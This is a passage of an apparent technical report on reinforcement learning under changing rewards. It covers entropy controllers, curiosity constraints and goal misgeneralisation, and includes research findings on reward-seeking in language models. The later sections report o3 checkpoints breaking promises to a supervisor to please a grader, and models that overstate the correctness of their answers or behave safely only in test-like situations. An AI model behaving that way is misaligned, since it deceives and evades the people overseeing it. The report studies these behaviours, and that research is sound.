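In the example with two actions worth 1 and 0, let the required entropy H₀ be 0.5 nats. At α = 1 the softmax policy has an entropy of 0.58, which is above H₀, so α falls. At α = 0.5 the entropy is 0.37, which is below H₀, so α rises. The entropy equals H₀ at α = 0.72, where the policy picks the better action 80% of the time. This α is also the reward gained per unit of entropy given up, so lowering H₀ by 0.01 would raise the reward by about 0.0072.

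Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for robots and other continuous tasks, sets its temperature in this way. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, constrain the average entropy, so that the policy can be more random in some states than in others. They train the temperature on the loss

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \alpha H_0\big]$$

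The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the slope of this loss is again the entropy minus the target. The method is gradient descent on the dual, except that it takes a step on α after each small improvement to the policy instead of first finding the best policy for the current α. The proof that this shortcut converges requires convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the shortcut worked in practice.

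In the constrained problem, multiplying every reward by ten should also raise the temperature tenfold, to 7.2 in the example, and the policy should still pick the better action 80% of the time. If a schedule had set the temperature to 0.72, the policy would instead pick the worse action only about once in a million choices. The two runs could have had identical temperatures and policies before the change, but only the one with the controller would return to its old behaviour.

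The constrained problem describes what the run solves, which may still differ from what its designers want. In their simulated benchmarks, Haarnoja and colleagues trained the policy to meet an entropy target but did not judge it by that target. They evaluated it using its mean action instead of sampled actions, which removed the randomness that the constraint had required.

The derivation for a KL penalty is the same apart from a sign. If the divergence from the reference policy must not exceed δ, the Lagrangian subtracts β(D_KL − δ) from the reward, and β rises when the divergence is too large. The KL controller described at the start of the report moves β in the same direction, though not necessarily by the amount the gradient would give. If the reference policy is frozen, the controller is searching for the multiplier β of one fixed problem. The constraint changes every round if the reference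 is the policy from the previous round.

### Constraints on curiosity

A novelty bonus can be derived from more than one constrained problem. Caron and colleagues treat the usual mixture of task reward and bonus as a way to maximise task reward while keeping the total bonus above a minimum. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) constrains the task reward instead. Its method, EIPO, maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as possible. A run with a constant bonus weight could correspond to either problem. If the weight can change, Caron and colleagues' constraint would raise it when the total bonus fell below its minimum, while EIPO's would lower it when task reward fell.

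EIPO multiplies the task reward by 1 + α and leaves the bonus unchanged, so α = 4 gives the bonus one fifth of the task reward's weight. The highest possible task reward is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a benchmark. When the policy trained with the bonus gets less task reward than the benchmark, EIPO raises α.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 61 Atari games by the probability of improvement, which is roughly the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating training without a bonus, compared with 49% for an ordinary RND bonus. It had a 59% chance of beating a version in which the bonus decayed linearly. In most games α rose during training, which is consistent with a fading schedule, but in some it fell. In *Carnival*, the score jumped late in training while α was falling,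 so a schedule that only reduced the bonus would have changed it in the wrong direction.

These results favour feedback over a shared schedule, but they do not show that EIPO solves its stated problem. If its benchmark were exactly the highest possible task reward, no policy could beat it, and α could never fall. α falls only when the policy trained with the curiosity bonus beats an imperfect benchmark, so the late exploration that seemed to help in *Carnival* depended on that imperfection. The RND bonus also keeps changing as its predictor learns, so part of the objective would still change even with a perfect constraint.

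### When no fixed price works

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best policy for a constrained problem may not be optimal for any weighted sum of its rewards, so some problems have no correct final weights. Suppose a robot must spend at least 40% of its time in each of two rooms and receives no reward while moving between them. For any fixed pair of weights, staying in the room with the higher weight yields more reward than patrolling. If the weights are equal, staying in either room is still better because moving wastes time.

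If a controller raises the weight of whichever room the robot neglects, the robot moves back and forth and can satisfy both requirements. But the weights never settle, and a policy saved at the end of training would stay in one room. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adding the weights to the state, as SOFE does with visit counts, and continuing to update them while the policy acts. The changing weights therefore become part of the finished system rather than just a temporary training aid.

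Entropy constraints on a single choice avoid this difficulty because each positive temperature has exactly one best policy, which already randomizes over actions.

### Clock schedules

A clock schedule has no such derivation, because its α does not depend on whether the policy meets a constraint. For each step, one can still find the entropy target for which the current α would be the right coefficient. In the two-action example, that target falls from 0.58 to 0 as α falls from 1 to 0. This only replaces a changing coefficient with a changing constraint. A controller whose target falls on a schedule, as in the experiment by Liao and colleagues described earlier, has a fixed constraint only while the target is constant.

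A clock schedule can still solve a fixed problem of another kind. Sethi and colleagues chose their falling temperature to balance two sources of error, so their fixed criterion was accuracy at the end of training. They derived the formula in advance, and it is right only if their assumptions about the task and the algorithm hold.

A fixed criterion can also lead to a schedule that responds to measurements without enforcing a constraint. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, study environments that themselves change, for example because a robot's physical properties drift. In a simplified model, they bound the reward lost in each round by a constant plus terms of the form

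$$C_1\,\frac{\xi}{\lambda} + C_2\,\lambda$$

Here ξ is how far the best policy has just moved, λ is the entropy weight, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A small weight makes the learner slow to adapt, while a large one adds needless randomness. The sum is smallest at λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so if ξ quadruples, the best weight doubles. The program cannot observe ξ directly, so it estimates ξ from the critic's prediction errors.

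Over 12 tasks, this schedule reduced the losses caused by drift and sped up recovery after sudden changes. The criterion, total reward lost relative to the best policy, stays fixed even though both that policy and the entropy weight change. Under this criterion, the weight should also rise after a disturbance, which a schedule based only on elapsed time would do only by coincidence.

### The process that chose the schedule

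Even if a run has no fixed objective of its own, the process that designed it may have one. Singh, Lewis and Barto gave this idea a precise form in the optimal reward problem. It begins with a distribution of environments, a learner and a measure of fitness F, which scores the learner's whole history h. The designer then looks for the reward function

$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\big[\,F(h) \mid \text{the learner trains on } r \text{ in } M\,\big]$$

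The best reward to train on need not be the fitness itself. Lidayan and colleagues report that Singh, Lewis and Barto concluded that this reward depends on regularities across the environments and on properties of the learner. In the two-machine example, the best reward differs between learners even though the fitness and the environments are the same. A learner that plans perfectly needs no bonus to try machine B, while one that compares only average payoffs needs a bonus of more than 0.5.

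Replacing r with a schedule gives a fixed problem, because the criterion for choosing a schedule stays the same while the loss changes during training. In the double-well example, a designer could compare the runs that start at k = −1 and k = 1 and pick the second, which ends with the lower loss.

Population-based training performs this search while the system trains. It runs many copies of the system with different coefficients, and from time to time replaces the weaker copies with duplicates of the stronger ones, slightly altering their coefficients. The schedule results from these replacements, so it depends on the score used to compare the copies. That score usually measures current performance, so a copy that explores too little can be selected because it does better at the next comparison, and the resulting schedule may not give the best final result.

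Meta-gradient methods calculate how a coefficient affects performance after an update. If the program takes a step on reward plus α times entropy, the effect of α on an outer score V is

$$\frac{dV}{d\alpha} = \lambda\, \nabla V(\theta')^{\top}\, \nabla H(\theta)$$

where θ′ is the parameters after the step and λ is the learning rate. The program raises α when more entropy would improve the outer score. Suppose V is the plain reward in the two-action example and the policy starts by choosing the better action 1% of the time. More randomness would make the better action more likely, so α rises. Once the policy chooses that action more than half the time, more randomness would make it less likely, and α falls. A fixed outer score thus produces a bonus that rises and then fades, and it predicts when the change should come. It looks only one step ahead, however, so it too can miss the best long-term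 schedule.

An experiment by Lidayan and colleagues shows how much the outer score matters. An outer program trained a network to play two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, with their positions assigned at random. The network had ten pulls to find the better machine. When the outer score included a direct bonus for pulling the first machine that had paid, the network learned to stay with that machine too often, even when it was the worse one. When the same quantity was added as a potential instead, the network learned the best strategy, and did so faster than with no added term. The theory of the outer problem predicts these results.

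Researchers also act as an outer loop when they try several schedules and publish those that score well. One can argue that research as a whole therefore selects methods for producing high reward, though researchers also care about cost, stability and whether a method works on many tasks. Sometimes they choose a schedule because they distrust the reward. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, used the preference reward only briefly to avoid reward hacking, so they cannot have been aiming to maximise it.

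An outer process also stops influencing a run once it has fixed the schedule. Researchers who wanted a different result might have chosen a different schedule, but nothing in the run can change that choice. In Pleines and colleagues' video-game experiment, the entropy bonus was meant to help the agent explore, but it kept fading at the same rate when the agent met a new kind of puzzle.

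## What does the trained agent pursue after its reward has changed?

A trained policy may pursue what its last reward function rewarded, what an earlier one rewarded, or a mixture of the two. It may also pursue reward itself, whatever produces it. As with the maze robot and the locked exit, these possibilities can lead to identical behaviour until the policy is in a new situation.

### Reward as a shaper and as a target

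Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a policy without becoming the policy's goal. The argument starts from the way policy-gradient methods use reward. In the simplest case, the update after an action a in situation s is

$$\Delta\theta = \lambda\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The reward r only scales the update. A high reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, which Turner describes by saying that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into the agent. But the policy takes the situation as its input and doesn't have to represent reward.

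Turner gives the example of a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Suppose the robot later learns that the button has this effect. Its training has never strengthened a tendency to press the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to start. A "reward optimizer", in Turner's sense, would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one.

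Training selects policies for high reward, but Turner argues that this does not mean they will aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Selection alone therefore does not determine which the policy will pursue. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

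Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly and do not learn to predict the environment. By contrast, a planner that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction does pursue predicted reward. A change in its reward predictions changes its behaviour at once, without retraining.

Model-free training can produce something similar if the policy receives its past rewards as an input. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with a 1% chance that they swap before each pull. A policy without memory learns to pull the lever that was better during training, and after a swap it keeps pulling that lever until further training changes its parameters. A network with memory can learn to detect swaps. If it starts out certain which lever is better, the best rule is to switch after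 four failures in a row. The network can follow this rule with frozen parameters, using its past rewards to choose the next lever.

Changing the reward helps distinguish a system that tracks reward from a policy that reward has only shaped. The system that tracks reward should follow the new one as soon as it has evidence of the change, while the shaped policy should keep traces of the old reward until later training removes them.

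### One goal after another

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how changing the goal during training affects what an agent pursues. The agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes, which they observed as images. Each maze contained an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

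Brown and Young trained one agent for 3 million steps on each of 12 possible goals, made by combining three colours with four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps, with one of the eight red or black objects as its goal. The main analysis covers these 108 agents, counting the 12 originals and their 96 copies. Another 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze, a distractor that had no effect on the reward, which brought the total to 298.

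Each test maze contained two objects from a set of 24, which included a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals. Brown and Young ran every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded how often it reached each object first. They defined an agent's preferences as these frequencies.

The 108 agents had never trained in a maze with two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test for this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determined how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Under this scoring, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, averaged across all agents and excluding near-ties.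 The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even between objects they had never seen in training.

Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour did, and the cross shape had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest effect, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Agents kept values from the first stage of training through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Brown and Young checked this across the whole set by comparing agents that differed only in one feature of their first goal, such as its colour. Agents valued a feature much more if it had been part of their first goal. The agents in each comparison had the same final goal, so the last reward alone cannot explain the difference.

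The last reward allowed such differences because each second-stage maze contained only one object. In mazes that contain only a red cross, a policy that heads only for crosses earns the same reward as one that also heads for anything blue. Earlier training can determine which of the two policies the run ends with, as with the tied policies in the section on entropy bonuses.

The values an agent learned early also limited those it learned later. An agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent's preference for red already led it to the red cross, so training strengthened that preference and added little value to the cross shape. For the same reason, some agents' rewards did not fall when the goal changed, although most agents' rewards fell and then recovered.

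Brown and Young compared pairs of agents that had trained on the same two goals in opposite orders. Both agents in a pair spent the same time on each goal, as in an exposure-matched curriculum. When the goals shared a feature, the two agents could still end with clearly different values. When the goals had no feature in common, order had no strong effect.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

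Brown and Young explain these results with a small model called latent policy gradients. The model replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, from which it computes a value for each colour and shape. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and an agent reaches a lone object with probability

$$p = \frac{e^v}{1+e^v}$$

The model then represents training as gradient ascent on p plus τ times the entropy of whether the agent reaches the object. The maximum is at v = 1/τ, which gives the softmax policy from the section on entropy bonuses, with a reward of 1 for success. τ describes how reliably the agents reach their goals. It is separate from the entropy bonus used to train them, which had a constant weight of 0.01.

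If a stage runs to convergence, it changes the ten numbers w to

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\|S^{\top}\phi\|^2}\; S^{\top}\phi$$

φ marks the two features of the current goal, and the matrix S describes how easily the network learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The numerator is the gap between the goal's target value and its current value. Each stage projects w onto the set of values that give the current goal its target value, and changes nothing else.

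With equal feature weights and no confusion, each stage divides the gap equally between the goal's colour and its shape. Suppose the target value is 4 and all features start at zero. Training on a red cross and then on a black cross, or in the reverse order, gives:

| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
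| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When the second stage of the first sequence begins, the black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. Closing the remaining gap of 2 adds 1 to the value of black and 1 to the value of cross. The increase for cross also raises the value of the red cross, which still has the 2 it gained for being red. The agent therefore ends up valuing its first goal more than its last. Training in the reverse order reverses the ranking of the two crosses.

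Two goals that share no feature do not interact in this way. Training on a red cross and a black ring, in either order, gives each of the four features a value of 2, so both goals are worth 4. A red ring is also worth 4, even though the agent has never trained on one.

By the same arithmetic, if training kept alternating between the red cross and the black cross, the first goal would stay ahead, but its lead would halve at every stage, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Frequent switching should therefore remove nearly all of the order effect. Brown and Young did not test this, since their longest sequence had two stages.

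With a target value of 4, agents would reach a lone goal 98% of the time. The fitted τ of 0.698 gives a target of about 1.43 and a success rate of 81%. The fitted weights are also far from equal. With these fitted parameters, the rule still favours the first of the two crosses in both orders, but less strongly. An agent that reaches one of the two crosses should choose its first goal over its last 65% of the time if the red cross came first, and 58% if the black cross did.

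### How much does order explain?

Brown and Young compared the model with two simpler versions. The "memoryless" version uses only the last stage of training. The "simultaneous" version uses both stages but ignores their order. The table shows each version's average error, measured as the KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices:

| Model | All agents | Held-out training sequences | Two-stage agents, after fitting only to one-stage agents |
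|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The memoryless version did clearly worse, so the first stage matters. The simultaneous version, which ignores order, came close to the full model. On held-out sequences, the gap between them was 0.002, smaller than the standard error of either figure.

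The last column gives a fairer comparison because the three versions make the same predictions for agents with one stage of training. After fitting to those agents, the versions differ only in how they combine two stages. Including the first stage reduced the error by 0.063, and accounting for the order of the stages reduced it by another 0.017. Order therefore mattered, but less than including the first stage did, at least as far as this model captures it. Brown and Young suggest that the model may not fully describe order effects.

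Brown and Young used only one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They trained each agent with a single random seed, so a difference between two agents could be due to chance, although the averages over many training sequences are more reliable. The reward changed abruptly and at most once, so the results don't show whether gradual changes have the same effect. The model also assumes that the values of colour and shape add up, which suits these objects but might not suit more complicated goals.

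### Training situations that separate two goals

The choice of training situations can also determine which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner (the proxy goal) earns nearly as much reward as going to the cheese (the true goal). A maze distinguishes the two goals if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the true goal.

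Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner then falls at most 0.005 short of the best average return. If training stops within 0.01 of the best return, it could stop at this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after deployment, and going to the corner in those mazes lowers the return by 0.8, the policy falls 0.72 short on average.

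Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than the error allowed in training, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not how likely a network is to learn it.

They also analyse a training objective based on regret, the difference between a policy's return in a maze and the best possible return there. An adversary picks the mazes where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy is trained to reduce its regret in those mazes. If a policy always goes to the corner, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable can therefore lose at most 0.01 on any distribution of the available mazes, including the one it meets in deployment.

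In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find a policy with low worst-case regret. More advanced versions failed less often. The approach requires engineers to have access, during training, to situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, and to reward the right behaviour there.

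A regret-based adversary produces an adaptive curriculum, but the theorem depends on which mazes can appear, not on their order. A fixed mixture can also rule out the corner policy if it contains enough distinguishing mazes. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in 5% of mazes, the policy would lose 0.04 on average, more than the tolerated 0.01.

The same reasoning suggests that training agents in mazes that contain both the old goal and the new one might stop them from valuing the old goal. A policy that preferred the old goal would lose reward in such a maze, so training would push against that preference. None of Brown and Young's 108 main agents trained in a maze that contained both its old goal and its new one.

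### Reward-seeking during one long run

Language models can have beliefs about how developers train them, so reward itself is another possible goal. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model can be hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because both get high scores wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

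To test whether a model follows its grader or its company's leaders, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the first copy broke the promise more often than the second, the model followed the grader more than the leaders.

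The documents had to describe the preferences of both the grader and the users. In earlier tests, the documents described only one party's preferences, and some models assumed that other parties shared them. If the documents had described only the grader's taste, a model might have followed it because it inferred that users had the same taste.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one long reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The share of promises that each version broke was:

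| Version of o3 | When the grader rewards completing the task | When the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Differences in the rate are more informative than its absolute level. In the earlier version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original value, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

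The trend also appeared in choices with no ethical content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the style the documents attributed to the grader. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders. The training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more likely to follow whatever the documents described.

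Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please one party each: the grader, users or company leaders. The test identified the right party each time. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Like the planner described earlier, the late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, without any reward for the new behaviour. This result bears on Turner's argument, but the test does not show why the model followed the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further changes to itself. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning rejects describing the late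 model as simply a seeker of reward, and writes that the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this does not contradict the result for o3, but it means reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

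Neither study compared schedules. Højmark and colleagues measured two stages of one run, so the increase could come from longer training, the choice of tasks or the model's growing ability to recognise how it is graded. Researchers could test a schedule by training two copies of a model with different early rewards and the same final reward, then applying the method to both.

Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model is already reward-seeking, further training might change only its beliefs about what graders reward in certain settings, and leave its tendency to follow graders intact. A final stage that rewards honesty could then produce a model that is honest only where it expects a grader to check.

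### Traits that spread alongside reward

A trait can become more common during training even if no reward depends on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w, which averages 1, and let s be 1 for answers that show the trait and 0 for the others. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the trait's frequency T as

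$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s)$$

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have the trait, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 50% of the other answers. If one step doubles the weight of every correct answer before rescaling, the trait's frequency rises from 20% to 21%. If training continues until only correct answers remain, it reaches 23%. It then stays there, because answers with and without the trait are now equally likely to be correct.

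The equation closely tracked the trait's frequency in GRPO simulations that varied the starting frequency and the correlation between trait and quality. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread, even if it would have been closely linked to reward.

When the reward changes during a run, the covariance between a trait and the reward can change too, and the effects of successive stages add up. A trait that correlates with reward in an early stage may spread, then persist through a later stage in which it makes no difference to reward. The later stage would remove it through selection only if answers with the trait earned less reward than answers without it. If an early stage narrows the policy until a trait disappears, a later reward can't reinforce that trait because the policy no longer produces it.

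Training can also enlarge a difference that doesn't affect the reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a case with two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward. Suppose a policy uses method A 20% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. The plain policy gradient reinforces more probable actions more strongly, so A gains faster than B. When the policy succeeds on 99% of attempts, it uses A on about 92% and B on about 7%. So if an early bonus had made A twice as common as B, its effect would grow after the bonus was removed. Natural policy gradient would instead keep the ratio at two to one.

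In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a toy model.

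A small calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each task has its own successful habit, and a general strategy of doing whatever the grader rewards works on every task. The general strategy starts far less likely, with a log-weight 10 below that of each habit. Each training step adds 0.01 to the log-weights of the current task's habit and the general strategy. After 2,000 steps on a single task, both have gained 20, so the habit keeps its lead. If the 2,000 steps are split equally among ten tasks, each habit gains only 2 while the general strategy gains 20, which puts it 8 ahead. The order of the tasks doesn't affect these totals, so a curriculum could favour reward-seeking through its variety alone.

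*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* relates the outcome of training on a sequence of objectives to whether the policy can tell the training environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to use shared circuitry for all of them. One predicted outcome is a conditional policy, which behaves differently in different environments. The answer-format experiment by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, is a simple case, since marking the required format in each input let the model satisfy both demands. Tests in only one kind of environment could miss what such a policy has learned to do in the others.

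Later training does not reliably remove shortcuts a model has learned either. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports experiments in four controlled environments, where language models learned shortcuts such as overstating the correctness of their answers or behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests. Some shortcuts spread during further training or became harder to remove. In some cases, a shortcut became more common while the models' ordinary scores held steady or improved.

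## What would count as a run pursuing an objective?

A trained agent's behaviour is evidence about its goal, but doesn't settle whether the training run had a goal of its own. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for attributing a goal to a process. One is whether the goal helps predict what the process does. Another is whether the process would act differently if its actions had different effects, and a third is whether it recovers after a disturbance.

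People use the word "loss" in four ways, which can blur the question. It can mean the numbers the computer calculates during training or the formula behind them. People also speak of a loss as capturing an intended goal, and of a trained system as wanting a low loss. A formula or a calculation is not a goal by itself. If a programming error flips the sign of the entropy bonus, the updates follow the faulty calculation, not the published formula.

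### Prediction, adaptation and recovery

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposes a test for whether a system has beliefs and desires. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional strategy, and argues that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. His earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) had said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone predicting its behaviour. The later essay adds that whether the strategy succeeds is an objective fact.

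The observer has to learn something new from the strategy. One could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes that it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that beforehand. Dennett also notes that people can predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as designed, without crediting it with a wish to wake anyone.

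*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25% of the time, so going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese is instead mostly on the left and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it will not adapt if the pipe gets wider.

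A further test separates ends from means. Suppose the mouse now finds cheese equally often wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

By this definition, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The finished policy generally does not count, because its parameters no longer change. Similarly, a thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues compare policies after learning has converged, so their test applies most directly to a single stage of training with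 a fixed loss.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites its current estimate mid-run, the next steps start to correct it. A team of builders also recovers if someone removes a few walls. Billiard balls are not an optimising system in this sense, because they come to rest somewhere else if someone moves one of them.

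Even Flint's own program does not recover from every disturbance. Overwriting the estimate with −1 would make it converge to −√2, because the loss has a second minimum there.

Flint's definition requires the target set to stay the same. Flint calls a system retargetable if a small change gives it a new target, as when someone edits a robot's memory so that it carries a vase to a different place. Flint also suggests that one could judge a system only up to some time T, since every real system eventually runs down. Each stage of a training run could then be an optimising system with its own target and end time.

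### Interfering with a three-stage run

These papers do not apply their tests to a loss that changes on a schedule, but we can do so with a simple thought experiment. The policy that chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0 is trained with an entropy weight of 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, each held long enough for the policy to settle. It picks the better action 73% of the time at the end of the first stage, 88% at the end of the second and 98% at the end of the third.

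Suppose someone changes the parameters halfway through the second stage so that the policy picks the better action only 20% of the time. Gradient steps bring that rate back to 88%, which is optimal for the current loss, rather than back to the first stage's 73% or straight to the third stage's 98%.

With several minima, whether a run recovers depends on the size of the disturbance. In the double-well example at k = 0.1, a run in the left valley returns there if someone moves it to −0.2, but moving it to 0 takes it past the barrier, and it then goes to the right valley.

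Now suppose someone swaps the rewards during the second stage, so that the other action is worth 1. The policy learns to pick that action 88% of the time. The training process therefore passes the causal test for its current objective. But nothing in the run swaps the rewards back. Similarly, if someone deletes the hardest tasks from the last stage of a fixed curriculum, the run continues without them.

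If the program reads the entropy weight from a list at every step, the effect of changing the weight depends on which copy someone changes. Overwriting the working value makes almost no difference, because the next step reads 0.5 from the list again. If someone changes the entry in the list to 2, the policy settles at 62% and nothing in the run corrects it.

A feedback controller does correct changes to the weight. When the required entropy is 0.5 nats, the controller settles at a weight of 0.72. If someone sets the weight to 2, the policy's entropy rises towards 0.66 nats, and the controller lowers the weight back to 0.72. But if someone changes the required entropy to 0.6 nats, the controller adjusts the weight to meet the new requirement and doesn't restore the old one.

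Gradient steps correct the parameters but not the loss, and a controller corrects the coefficient but not its target. An engineer who monitors the run might notice a wrong entry in the list and restore the correct value. The engineer is then part of the system that recovers, as the builders are part of Flint's system.

One can also interfere with the timing. Suppose a low learning rate leaves the policy at 60% when the first stage is due to end. A fixed schedule would start the second stage anyway, but a curriculum that opens new tasks only when the policy has passed the old ones would stay in the first stage. Its later stages therefore depend on what the policy achieved in the earlier ones.

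### Where the process begins and ends

Kenton and colleagues' test for means and ends gives different answers depending on whether one includes the engineers. Suppose researchers discover that the first stage has no effect on the final policy. Its gradient steps would still raise the first-stage objective, so that objective is an end for the updates alone. But engineers who used the first stage only to improve the final policy would drop it, so the objective is a means for the engineers and the run together.

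Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence. If a causal model leaves out the quantity a system ultimately serves, their method labels the causes of that quantity as goals instead. A causal diagram that ends with the first stage would therefore show the first loss as a goal, even if the engineers chose it to serve the third.

They find something similar in a reinforcement learning system with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts their reward. A detailed diagram has two agents, with the actor aiming to choose the actions that the critic rates highest and the critic aiming to predict accurately. A coarser diagram has one agent, which seeks reward. Both diagrams are correct, so a run could likewise have several short-term goals in a detailed description and a single goal in a coarser one.

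*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more basic objection that Kenton and colleagues' method relies on "mechanism variables", which represent how the model's other variables behave, but doesn't specify which variables should count as mechanisms. One can write essentially the same model with or without them, and the method identifies an agent only in the version that has them.

### Plans and changing preferences

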